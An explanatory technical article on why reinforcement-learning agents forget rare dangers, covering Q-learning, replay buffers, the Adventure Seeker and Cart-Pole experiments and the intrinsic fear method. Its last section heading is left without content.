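# Forgetting of rare dangers by reinforcement-learning agents

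## How a reinforcement-learning agent learns to avoid danger, and how it can forget

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method on video games, robots and language models. An agent usually learns about a danger by running into it. A walking robot, for example, receives a penalty when it falls, and after enough falls it learns to stay upright. From then on it gathers no new experience of falling. If it keeps learning from uneventful experience, it can lose the skill of staying upright and fall again.

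Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named this pattern after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth whose boulder rolled back down the hill each time he pushed it up. They define a catastrophe state as an outcome that a good policy should reach rarely or never, such as a fall or a collision. A danger state is one from which the agent can reach a catastrophe state within a few steps. This second definition makes sense only because moving from one physical situation to another takes time, so a parked car is not under water one second later.

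### Rewards, values and the Q-learning update

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot, its position and what its sensors register), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a next state. These four items together make up one transition. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent's aim, in the standard formulation that Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, set out, is to maximise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

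G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that arrives on the fifth step from now lowers the return by about 6.6.

Many agents do not learn a policy directly. They learn a Q-function, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The policy then comes for free: in each state, take the action with the highest Q-value. To keep exploring, the agent usually takes a random action some small fraction of the time. After each transition from s to s′ with reward r, the Q-learning rule corrects the estimate:

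Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is the sum of the first two terms in the brackets, which are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

Suppose a warehouse robot stands at the edge of a loading dock. If it goes forward, it falls, receives a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, so the target includes no future value. Turning back is worth 0. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the first fall lowers the value of "forward" to −1, the second lowers it to −1.9, and further falls would bring it close to −10. After the first fall, "turn back" already has the higher value.

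The penalty need not spread to earlier states. One step before the edge, going forward leads to a state whose best action is still to turn back, and the rule uses only that action's value. As long as an escape exists, the agent's safety can therefore depend on the values of a few actions right next to the disaster. But when a car is skidding and no steering can save it, the low value spreads back to the moment when braking would still have helped.

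### Why a table keeps what a network can lose

The simplest Q-function is a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. An update changes only the entry for the pair the agent has just tried, as the course notes *Q-Learning* point out. If the robot spends a year in other parts of the warehouse, the entry for "forward at the edge" will still be −1. Watkins, who devised Q-learning, showed in 1989 that the table version finds an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every pair and a few weak conditions hold.

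A table preserves an entry only while the agent leaves it alone or the world behind it stays the same. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained table-based agents to reach a goal on a graph in as few steps as possible, then gave them a second task. The agents then did worse on the first task, by amounts that varied widely from trial to trial. When the goal changes, the same state and action need a new value, which overwrites the old one. If the world stays fixed and the agent merely stops visiting a danger, the table keeps the value it learned for that danger.

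Tables are hopeless for most problems of interest. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, described the state of the Atari game Pong by 128 numbers, each between 0 and 255. That allows for more than 10³⁰⁸ states, and a table would need several entries for each. A neural network replaces the table with a formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights θ, produce a Q-value for any state at all, including states that the agent has never seen. The update now changes the weights:

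θ ← θ + α [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

Here y is the same target as before, and the gradient ∇Q gives how strongly each weight affects the value being updated. The update changes every weight that helped to produce that value. Because the same weights also produce the values of other states, those values change too. Lin drew this contrast with the table in the 1992 work that introduced experience replay, noting that training a network on one input state affects its output for many or all of the others.

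In an invented example of this mechanism, the robot detects only whether it is in a corridor and whether it sees a yellow line. It calculates the value of going forward by adding a corridor weight and a line weight, each counted only when its feature is present. The dock edge is at the end of a corridor and has a yellow line. Early training covers plain corridor, where going forward is worth 1, and the dock edge, where it is worth −10. The weights settle at 1 for the corridor and −11 for the line, which give the correct value in both cases. Turning back is worth 0 everywhere, so the robot turns back at the dock edge.

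The robot's route now takes it through an open hall, where yellow lines mark harmless parking bays. It takes a few random steps forward and learns that driving over these lines is worth 1. Training on the hall and the plain corridor, with no transitions from the dock edge, changes the line weight from −11 to 1. The robot now values "forward" at the dock edge at 1 + 1 = 2, which is higher than the value of turning back, so it drives off the dock.

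Real networks have far more than two weights and can treat the dock edge as an exception. How much they forget depends on how much the internal activity for different states overlaps. Psychologists found the problem before it became widespread in reinforcement learning. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that made it known. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were at 1%, and by 15 rounds the network got none right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually.

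Researchers call this abrupt loss catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. "Catastrophic" describes the forgetting and is unrelated to catastrophe states, so the term also applies when a network abruptly forgets something harmless.

French's review also reports that networks that seem to have forgotten everything can often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases where the loss was more complete. The review adds that networks first trained on a random sample of a highly regular domain showed no catastrophic interference when they learned more of it. Neither finding helps much with rare dangers, because the agent must still fail at least once more before it relearns a danger. A danger is also often an exception to the regularity, like the one yellow line in the warehouse that marks a drop.

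In reinforcement learning, replacing tables caused problems during the 1990s, mostly instability. Boyan and Moore (1994), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that replacing the table with a function approximator (any formula that generalises across states, such as a network) could yield an entirely wrong policy even in very benign cases. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, reported both notable successes and notable disappointments, and proved convergence for a wide class of temporal-difference methods, the family that includes Q-learning. These results concern learning that fails to settle, which is a wider problem than forgetting. Much later, *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the link between the two measurable. It defined a measure of interference for Q-learning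 networks and found that this measure correlated with unstable performance across a variety of architectures.

### Replay buffers and fresh rollouts

What a network loses depends on what it continues to train on, and agents get their training data in two main ways.

Some agents store their experience and reuse it. Lin proposed experience replay because an agent that learns from each experience only once wastes the rare ones and those that involved damage. The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, so it can learn from a single fall many times. The best-known agent of this type is DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games in 2015. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) gives its settings. The buffer holds the latest 1,000,000 transitions, each is equally likely to be sampled, and the network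 is updated once every four actions. When the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest one, even if the oldest is the only recorded fall.

Other agents learn from fresh rollouts, which are stretches of experience collected with the current policy. They make actions that led to high returns more likely and other actions less likely, then discard the data and run the new policy. A danger therefore disappears from the training data almost as soon as the policy avoids it. If the policy gives the fatal action a probability of one in a billion, a rollout of a few thousand steps will almost never contain it. These agents also forget, as *Trial without Error* (2017) found with one that had mastered Pong.

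A buffer often helps a network, but it is not always safer. Zhang and Sutton compared learning from each transition as it comes with learning from buffers of different sizes, on the same small maze. With a table, learning on the spot solved the maze in about 1,000 episodes, and the best of the buffers held only 100 transitions. With a network, learning on the spot and learning from the 100-transition buffer both failed completely, which Zhang and Sutton put down to the network fitting recent transitions and forgetting earlier ones. A buffer of 10,000 worked well, while buffers of 100,000 and more failed to find the best route. On a simulated moon landing, however, a network that learned on the spot was among the best.

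Replay can also protect skills when the task changes. *Experience replay for continual learning* reports that a method that mixes replayed and new experience greatly reduced forgetting when agents learned several tasks. But replay protects only what is still in the store, and newer systems also favor recent data. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a filter that allows stored attempts into training only if they are compatible with the current policy. The acceptance rate drops sharply with age, though the filter also rejects some of the newest attempts. It would probably reject a stored failure that the current policy no longer produces.

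### The cycle

Put together, these pieces produce a loop:

1. The agent explores, fails now and then, and trains on data D, which contain the failures. This gives a policy that avoids the danger.
2. The safe policy collects new data, D′. They contain no failures, or hardly any, because the policy works.
3. The agent trains on D′. The weights shift to fit the states it now visits, and the values of danger states shift along with them, with no data to correct them. If a fatal action comes to look best, the agent fails again.

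The new failure adds fresh examples to the data, and the cycle repeats. Lipton and colleagues compare such an agent to a self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to remember that this is undesirable. They found the cycle even in toy control problems.

A table-based agent goes through the first two steps but not the third. The same is true of a network that has stopped learning, since its weights no longer change. Step 3 is also a matter of degree. If the network already fits D′ perfectly, its errors are zero and nothing changes. In practice the errors rarely stay at zero, because the agent keeps improving and reaching slightly different states, and because each target depends on the network's own changing estimates.

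A larger penalty can delay forgetting but does not prevent it. The penalty enters the calculation only as the reward r in the target of a transition that ends in the catastrophe. When no sample contains such a transition, the penalty does not appear in the update, whether it is 10 or 1,000. In the warehouse example, a penalty of 1,000 starts the line weight at −1,001 instead of −11, but training in the hall still carries it to 1, and "forward" at the dock edge still ends up worth 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fatal action becomes the preferred one after 60 updates on the hall's yellow lines, compared with 18 under the original penalty of 10. Lipton and colleagues likewise argue that large negative rewards do not solve the problem for DQN, because the updated Q-function stops discouraging the catastrophe once the buffer has lost the relevant trajectories.

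Random exploration regularly reminds an agent of a danger that is a single wrong move away, but each reminder is a real failure. Reminders become scarce when a catastrophe takes several wrong moves in a row. For example, an agent with two actions that acts at random a tenth of the time makes any particular wrong move with probability 0.05. The probability of five in a row is about 3 in 10 million, so an agent that otherwise acts safely would reach the catastrophe about once in three million steps.

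### How quickly a danger leaves the training data

DQN's settings allow an exact estimate. Suppose the buffer is full with 1,000,000 transitions, and the agent makes one update every 4 steps using a batch of 32. Suppose also that 100 dangerous transitions have just entered the buffer close together, and that the agent behaves safely from then on.

Over the next million steps, the agent makes 250,000 updates and draws 8,000,000 samples. Each stored transition is one millionth of the buffer, so the agent replays it 8 times on average before overwriting it. The agent replays the 100 dangerous transitions about 800 times in total, or once every 1,250 steps. New transitions then overwrite them, and the agent replays no dangerous transitions until it fails again.

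A large buffer also delays learning from a new experience, a drawback that Zhang and Sutton emphasise. If this agent fell once and stored the fall as a single transition, it would take another 125,000 steps, on average, before first training on that transition.

Enlarging the buffer to 10,000,000 transitions keeps the dangerous ones ten times as long, but the agent replays them a tenth as often, so the total is again about 800 replays, spread over a longer period. For ordinary game scores, Fedus and colleagues found that this tenfold enlargement left DQN's performance practically unchanged (+0.1% or −0.4%, depending on what else they held constant), while Rainbow, a later agent with several additions to DQN, gained 28.7% or 18.3%. They did not count rare failures, but one of their side results is relevant. With a large buffer, Rainbow did better in most games when the data came only from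 its newest policies, but much worse in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games in which rewards are very rare. Recent experience may lack rare penalties just as it may lack rare rewards.

The remaining option is to delete nothing and sample uniformly from the whole history. After t steps the dangerous transitions make up 100/t of the store. The agent draws 8 samples per step, so it replays dangerous ones at a rate of 800/t per step. Adding this up from step T₁ to step T₂ gives

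800 × ln(T₂ / T₁)

replays, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the failures happen around step 1,000,000, the two schemes compare as follows.

| Stretch of training | Expected replays, first-in-first-out buffer | Expected replays, full history |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 2 million | 800 | 555 |
| Steps 2 to 3 million | 0 | 324 |
| Steps 10 to 11 million | 0 | 76 |
| Steps 100 to 101 million | 0 | 8 |

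During the first million steps, a buffer that keeps the agent's full history gives it less practice with the danger than the ordinary buffer does. After that it gives more, and it never stops replaying the danger. But each further 555 replays take twice as much training as the previous 555, and the danger's share of the data falls from one sample in 10,000 to one in a million by step 100 million. This is why Lipton and colleagues expect forgetting even in agents that sample uniformly from all their experience.

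The arithmetic cannot show when forgetting begins. Eight reminders among eight million other samples may be enough if the network uses mostly different weights for the danger states and the states the agent now visits, and useless if it uses mostly the same ones. But under both schemes, the amount of practice depends on how long ago the failure happened, regardless of how bad it was. Changing this requires changing which experiences the buffer keeps or how often the agent draws them.

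## Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole: agents that keep repeating the same failure

In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of their 2018 paper, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) looked for this cycle in two tasks simple enough to solve on paper. In both tasks, a DQN kept failing at a steady rate throughout training. It is less clear whether forgetting was the cause, but the tasks' rules are simple enough to check that claim with some arithmetic.

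### A hill with an edge

Adventure Seeker, which Lipton and colleagues designed to bring out the problem, puts a player on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The player's position s is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. The player can only go left or right. Each move covers 0.01 in the chosen direction, plus a random shove η from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01:

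s′ = s ± 0.01 + η

Each step gives a reward equal to s, so the player gets more reward by staying higher up. A move that would end above 1 or below 0 is a fall and ends the episode. Falling has no separate penalty, so the player loses only the rewards that would have followed.

Because the typical shove is as large as a step, the risk changes very quickly near the edge.

| Position | Chance of falling on a step right | Chance of falling on a step left |
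|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.003% | 0.0000001% |
| 0.97 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 2.3% |

A good policy is to choose a threshold, go right below it and go left above it. An infant could grasp this, Lipton and colleagues remark. The player then hovers around the threshold. By the usual estimate for a random walk that drifts back towards a line, the chance of straying a distance d above the threshold shrinks in proportion to

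exp(−2 × 0.01 × d / 0.01²) = exp(−200d)

so each extra 0.01 of safety margin makes falls about seven times rarer. A threshold of 0.95 leads to a fall roughly once in 10,000 steps, and a threshold of 0.90 roughly once in 200 million. A player who always goes right falls after about 50 steps, having collected fewer than 40 points. With a threshold of 0.90, the player passes that total at about the same time and then goes on earning 0.9 per step.

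### What the DQN did

The DQN quickly found a near-optimal threshold policy. As training continued, it swung between that policy and one that always moved right, whether it learned from each transition as it came or used a replay buffer. The swings evened out, and in every run the network soon reached a constant number of falls per step, which further training did not reduce.

The failing policy is what we would expect if the network had forgotten only what it had learned about the edge. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the threshold is 0.90. Halfway up the hill, both actions are worth about 83 points, and going right is better by only about 0.65, because a wrong step wastes little more than the time needed to walk back. Near the top, going left is better, and by a much larger margin. Counting only the risk of an immediate fall, the margin is about 2 points at 0.97, 14 at 0.98 and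 more than 40 at 0.99. Nearly all the evidence for ever turning back therefore comes from the last 0.03 of the hill. If the network loses the values in that strip, going right looks best everywhere. A player with a threshold of 0.90 spends only about three steps in a million there, which provides very little training for a network that keeps changing.

A DQN might not choose 0.90, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the threshold that earns the most is about 0.95. A player who uses that threshold spends roughly 6% of the time above 0.97, so the training data always include experience near the edge, with a new fall about every 10,000 steps. The game therefore rewards the player for going near an avoidable catastrophe, whereas Lipton and colleagues assume that an optimal policy never does. In Adventure Seeker, the danger drops out of the data only if the agent plays more cautiously than its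 reward encourages.

The 2018 version of the paper describes the result a little differently. In that version, the DQN first avoids the edge and then, "owing to the shape of the reward function", collapses to always going right, although the paper still reports that it dies periodically. An agent that always goes right falls every 50 steps and soon fills its data with falls, so if forgetting is the cause, the agent should recover after each collapse. A lasting collapse would need another explanation.

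### Cart-Pole and its four ways to fail

In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise, the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It receives a reward of 1 for every step until the episode ends, which happens when the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but in the 2016 experiments a typical DQN failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, and its failures again settled at a constant rate.

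The total is less informative than the constant rate, because it includes the failures from which the agent first learned to balance. Tracking the four kinds of failure separately could have provided a better test. If the agent forgets, different kinds should dominate at different times. An agent that has stopped running off the left end collects no more data about the left end, so that failure should return after a long absence, while the agent still handles the dangers it has met recently. A policy that had never mastered the task would mix all four kinds throughout. Distinguishing these cases requires a log of failures by kind rather than a single running total.

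Cart-Pole gives a reward of 1 on every safe step, so the agent earns no extra reward for moving towards the edge of the screen or letting the pole tilt. The steady failures on Cart-Pole must therefore have a cause other than a reward that rises towards the danger, which could explain the failures on the hill in Adventure Seeker.

### Other explanations for a constant failure rate

A network that takes position as its input tends to produce values that change gradually. In all of the agent's safe experience on the hill, higher is better, so the network may continue that trend past the edge. Lipton and colleagues argued in 2018 that rewards that increase as an agent approaches danger are not limited to toy problems. They imagined a robot barber that is praised for a closer shave, which encourages it to press harder and at a steeper angle.

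Extrapolation partly explains how forgetting works, because it sets the direction in which the values drift once no data constrain them. It becomes a rival explanation if the network never learned the edge properly. The small networks in the 2018 experiments, with one hidden layer of 128 units, may have struggled to fit a 40-point drop into 3% of the input range while also getting differences of less than one point right elsewhere. If so, the agent should go wrong even while it trains on plenty of falls, and dividing the hill into 100 separate cells should fix the problem.

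**Unstable targets.** The 2016 paper includes the discount factor γ in its general account of Q-learning but omits it from the target it prints for the new method. This may be only a slip in the formula. If the program also omitted γ, the correct value of a safe position on the hill, with a threshold of 0.90, would be about 180 million points (0.9 per step for 200 million steps). The estimates would climb throughout any realistic run, while the values of moving left and right from the middle of the hill would differ by less than one point. A relative error too small to notice could then reverse the choice.

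The printed formulas also compute each target with the network's current weights. The 2015 DQN used a separate copy of the network, updated only occasionally, to keep the targets stable. Instability of this kind resembles the problems that Boyan and Moore, and Gordon, found in the 1990s, and it can occur without any loss of data. If it is the cause, the agent's behavior should swing even when it is trained on a fixed data set full of falls, and restoring γ and the separate copy should steady it. The agent should also sometimes switch to always going left, but the published description mentions only the right.

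Q-learning's target does not account for the agent's own random exploratory actions, so a DQN that had learned the hill perfectly would settle near 0.95, just as it would if it never acted randomly. If one action in ten were random, it would fall from there about once in 1,000 steps, ten times as often as without exploration. If it settled near 0.90 instead, it would fall about once in 700,000 steps. So even an agent that forgets nothing can keep failing at a rate that more training does not reduce.

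This explains the straight line on a chart of falls, but not the swings to always going right, which are changes in the policy itself. For Cart-Pole, the published description mentions only a constant rate of failure and no such change, so exploration is harder to rule out. There, too, a few random pushes in the wrong direction can bring down a pole that the agent would otherwise have kept up.

**Loss of plasticity.** More recent work has found that long training can also make these agents worse at learning. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents of the same general type lost the ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a sequence of Atari games. An agent that has forgotten a skill can learn it again, whereas one that has lost plasticity learns poorly from any data. If this were happening on the hill,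 the agent should take longer each time to recover from always going right, and it should fall more and more often. In the 2016 runs, the rate of falls was constant and the agent repeatedly returned to the threshold policy, which is evidence against this explanation. The hill also stayed the same throughout training, unlike the games in the 2023 study.

### Experiments that would tell them apart

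Lipton and colleagues do not report switching learning off and letting the agent keep playing, an experiment that *Trial without Error* later ran with Pong. The main candidate explanations predict different results for that experiment and two others.

| Cause | Stop learning during a safe phase, keep exploring | Keep learning, stop exploring | Put falls into every training batch |
|---|---|---|---|
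| Forgetting | Only falls due to exploration remain | Swings continue | Swings stop |
| Network too smooth to fit the edge | Only falls due to exploration remain | Swings continue | Little change |
| Unstable targets | Only falls due to exploration remain | Swings continue | Swings continue |
| Random exploration | Falls continue at the same rate | Falls become much rarer | Little change |

Switching learning off would isolate the effect of exploration, but it could not distinguish forgetting from an overly smooth network or unstable targets. Making that distinction requires keeping the falls in the training data. Lipton and colleagues tried something close to this by sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the network. The 2018 version of their paper reports, in one sentence and without numbers, that this did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

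In Adventure Seeker, this result counts against the simplest version of the forgetting account. The player can turn back until the last step, so an agent that remembers how that step ends should be safe, and the extra samples showed that step. But the result is weak evidence without knowing how heavily the sampling favoured falls or how long the falls were kept. The Cart-Pole result is easier to reconcile with forgetting. Lipton and colleagues noticed that a warning five moves before the failure comes too late to save the pole. The agent has to act earlier, in states that a sample of final moments leaves out, and it may have forgotten the values of those states as well.

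They concluded that the agent needs a notion of a danger zone around each catastrophe. To provide this, they added intrinsic fear, a separate network that learns to recognise danger and lowers the value of states near a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN on both tasks. This does not show whether forgetting caused the falls, because a wider safety margin would reduce them whatever the cause. On the hill, with one action in ten random, moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would make falls about 700 times rarer, even for an agent that had never forgotten anything.

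## Intrinsic fear: a separate model trained to recognise danger

Intrinsic fear adds a danger model to a DQN, a separate network that Lipton and colleagues call a fear model. It takes in a state and outputs a number F between 0 and 1, intended to be the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. The agent then receives a penalty proportional to F. Lipton and colleagues had in mind the way a scolding can teach a child to be careful with knives before anyone gets hurt.

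### From recorded failures to a penalty

The method needs a catastrophe detector, a function that returns 1 if the state the agent has just reached is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. Besides the usual replay buffer, the agent keeps a list of danger states and a list of safe states. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts and stores the transition in its replay buffer, as any DQN would.
2. If the detector finds a catastrophe, the agent copies the last k states of the episode into the danger list and all the earlier ones into the safe list. The number k is the fear radius. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all its states go into the danger list.
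3. The Q-network trains on a batch from the replay buffer, with the danger penalty included in its targets.
4. The danger model trains on a batch of its own. Half the states come from the danger list and carry the label 1, and half come from the safe list and carry the label 0.

For a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the target in step 3 is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

or simply r − λ if s′ ends the episode. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker it was 40, while a step on the hill earns at most 1, so an output of 0.025 is enough to cancel the best possible reward for a step.

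Before training, the danger model's outputs are meaningless. If they were near 0.5, the agent would lose 20 points in every state on the hill. Lipton and colleagues therefore raise λ gradually from 0 to its full value, over 1,000 moves on the hill and a million on Cart-Pole. The pseudocode uses the reduced value only for transitions that end an episode. This is probably a mistake, since it would give the early outputs full weight in all other transitions.

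The half-and-half batches are the main protection against forgetting. In the earlier calculation, 100 dangerous transitions in a buffer that never deletes anything were replayed about 8 times in total between steps 100 million and 101 million. A danger model that trains on a batch of 32 at every step draws 16 million danger states over the same period, 16 per batch, however long ago the failures happened. Its labels also stay the same, whereas a Q-network's targets change with its own estimates.

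These batches also distort the output. Danger states are much rarer in real experience than in a batch that is half full of them, so the model overestimates the danger. Suppose that one recorded state in 1,000 is a danger state. A perfectly trained model would then give these outputs:

| Real chance that a catastrophe follows within the radius | Output F | Penalty with λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
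| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.91 | 36 |

F therefore measures how risky a state is compared with the average state, and is no longer a probability of catastrophe. With λ at 40, the penalty for a state with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe is larger than the most reward the agent can get in one step.

### How early the warning has to come

On Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues began with a short fear radius, and the results varied from run to run. Some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical DQN. In the unsuccessful runs, the danger model output more than 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure. A Cart-Pole move lasts a fiftieth of a second, so the agent had a tenth of a second's warning, too little to keep the pole from falling. In the more successful runs, the model's outputs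 were often between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspected that this gradation between mild and imminent danger gave the DQN a richer signal, and they widened the radius to 20 moves, or 0.4 seconds.

The short radius covered states that *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls irrecoverable. These states are not yet failures, but no sequence of actions can prevent one. The paper's example is a car that is already too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop, even if it brakes at once. If the fear radius covers only irrecoverable states, the agent receives the penalty only when it can no longer avoid failure.

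In principle a short radius should still work, because Q-learning passes the low value of a state where catastrophe is unavoidable back to the last state where a different action would have helped. But this protection depends on values in the Q-network, which it may forget. A wider radius applies the penalty directly to states where the agent still has a choice, and relies on the danger model to retain the information about them.

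The graded outputs could also be a result of success rather than its cause. An agent that already balances well often tilts the pole and recovers, which puts similar tilts in both lists, and a model trained on such a mixture gives intermediate outputs. Repeated runs at 5 and at 20 moves would separate the two explanations. Lipton and colleagues do add that on many problems the best radius was wider than prior knowledge would suggest.

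### What the penalty can cost, and how large it has to be

A penalty changes the agent's goal, so the policy that does best with the penalty may earn less of the original reward. Theorem 1 in the 2018 version of the paper limits this loss. It assumes that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and that F is zero outside the danger zone. Write J(π) for the average reward per step under a policy π, and J_F(π) for the same average after the penalties. Let π* be an optimal policy for the original task and π̃ an optimal policy for the penalised one. If π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then

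J(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε

The proof of the theorem chains three inequalities. F is at most 1, so π* incurs a penalty of at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, which gives J_F(π*) ≥ J(π*) − λε. No policy does better than π̃ under the penalties, so J_F(π̃) ≥ J_F(π*). Penalties cannot raise a policy's total, so J(π̃) ≥ J_F(π̃).

With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the penalty reduces reward by at most 0.04 per step. Once ε exceeds 0.025, the bound is uninformative, because λε is greater than 1 and no policy can lose more than 1 per step. If ε is zero, the penalty does not reduce reward. An early version of the paper includes only this case, with the conclusion that the optimal policy stays the same.

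Adventure Seeker falls on the wrong side of this line. Its danger zone can be taken as everything above 0.95, since five steps to the right from there lead to the edge. The policies that earn the most stay around 0.95 or higher, so they spend at least half their time in the zone, and λε is at least 20. The proof never uses the fact that π* is optimal, so a cautious policy with a threshold of 0.90 can replace it. That policy earns about 0.90 per step and spends roughly 1.5 steps in 10,000 above 0.95, so the penalties reduce its reward by about 0.006 per step. The best policy under the penalty must therefore earn at least 0.894 per step, which is a small loss because no policy can earn more than 1.

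Theorem 2 drops the assumption that the danger model is perfect. It bounds how much worse an agent does when it plans with a model learned from a limited number of labelled states instead of a perfect one. The bound shrinks as the number of labelled states grows. It is larger when λ is larger or when the classifier is more flexible and so needs more data. Planning with a smaller discount factor makes the agent less sensitive to the model's errors but adds a separate error, because the agent neglects the more distant future. Bounds of this kind assume that the labelled states are a fair sample of the states where the agent will use the model. An agent whose policy keeps changing does not provide such a sample, which is also what caused the forgetting problem.

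Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes. Setting λ to zero satisfies Theorem 1 with no loss of reward, but it also removes all protection. Both theorems compare policies that are already optimal for their respective goals, and do not guarantee that a network in training will reach such a policy or stay there.

Thomas and colleagues worked out how large a penalty must be before an optimal policy avoids every unsafe state. They assume a world without randomness, in which any irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps. In the worst case, the agent collects the maximum reward on each of those steps, while the safe alternative gives the minimum reward forever. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their condition amounts to a single final penalty of more than 5.2 points when H is 5, and more than 22.3 when H is 20. The 40 points that Lipton and colleagues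 used on the hill exceed both figures, although the random shoves there mean that no policy is perfectly safe. The fear factor they used for the Atari games, 0.5, is below both.

Later papers study how to choose the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) notes that an agent learns unsafe actions if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. *ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest penalty for which an optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states, and estimates it while the agent trains, so the designer does not have to guess it.

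### Results on five tasks

On both toy tasks, agents with intrinsic fear failed far less often than identical DQNs without it. In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5, every agent stopped falling within 14 episodes. Lipton and colleagues call this immortality. The term can't be literally true because random shoves on the hill can still cause a fall, but a wide enough safety margin makes falls too rare to notice.

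They also tested a variant of the DQN based on expected SARSA, which values the next state by averaging over the actions the agent would actually take, including random ones. They wanted to check whether the repeated failures occurred because Q-learning evaluates a different policy from the one it follows. The variant still failed repeatedly on both toy tasks. This result also weakens the explanation based on random exploration, because a learner that accounts for its own random moves should stay further from danger.

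In the three Atari games, the radius was 5 and every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three, but the evidence about safety differs between them.

In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that shoots fish and must surface for air. Agents with intrinsic fear scored much higher than the DQN but died about as often. They died less in early training, then switched to a style of play in which they scored more but also died more. This is unsurprising given the low fear factor. If each scoring event counts as 1, as is usual for a DQN on Atari, the penalties leading up to a death total about 3 at most. A risky dive therefore increases the total reward whenever it gains more than those penalties plus what the agent would have scored with the lost life.

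In *Asteroids*, where the player shoots rocks and must avoid colliding with them, Lipton and colleagues describe the improvement as more dramatic. In *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a busy road and scores only when it reaches the far side. The DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The DQN had no scoring skill to forget, so the *Freeway* result is evidence that danger penalties can speed up learning when rewards are rare. The penalties probably helped the network distinguish between actions while every score was still zero.

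Only the toy tasks support the claim that intrinsic fear stops repeated failures, and even there a larger safety margin could explain the result. Removing the old entries from the danger list while keeping the margin the same would show how much the memory contributes.

### Why replaying failures more often did not help

Sampling failures more often comes closest to such an experiment, and it did not improve on the DQN. Both this approach and intrinsic fear give the agent extra training on old failures, so something else must explain their different results.

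Intrinsic fear covers more of the run-up to a failure than replaying the failure more often does. With a radius of 20, a single fall on Cart-Pole provides 20 labelled danger states, most of them from when the pole could still be saved. Extra replays of the fall's last moment provide none of these earlier states.

The danger penalty also gives the agent a reason to keep a wider safety margin, while replay leaves the reward unchanged. A comparison based on the number of falls will therefore favour intrinsic fear even if neither agent forgets anything.

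But replaying falls more often should itself have made the player on the hill more cautious. At 0.97, a step to the right leads to a fall 2.3% of the time. If the agent replays falls ten times as often as other transitions and does not correct for this, falls make up 19% of its training on that step, and turning back looks much better than it is. This makes the lack of any improvement hard to explain, unless the extra replay was mild or the network's targets were too unstable for better data to help.

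*Including “fear” and “curiosity” in RL applied to robot navigation* describes a later method that does weight replay by danger. It scores each stored experience by how threatening and how unfamiliar it is, and adjusts how often the agent uses it. The system learned faster and drove more safely, in simulation and in the real world. But it also restricts the policy when it predicts a hazard, so the gains cannot be credited to the sampling alone. The two findings are compatible if replaying dangerous experience helps mainly when something else keeps the agent out of the danger zone.

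### When the failures stop

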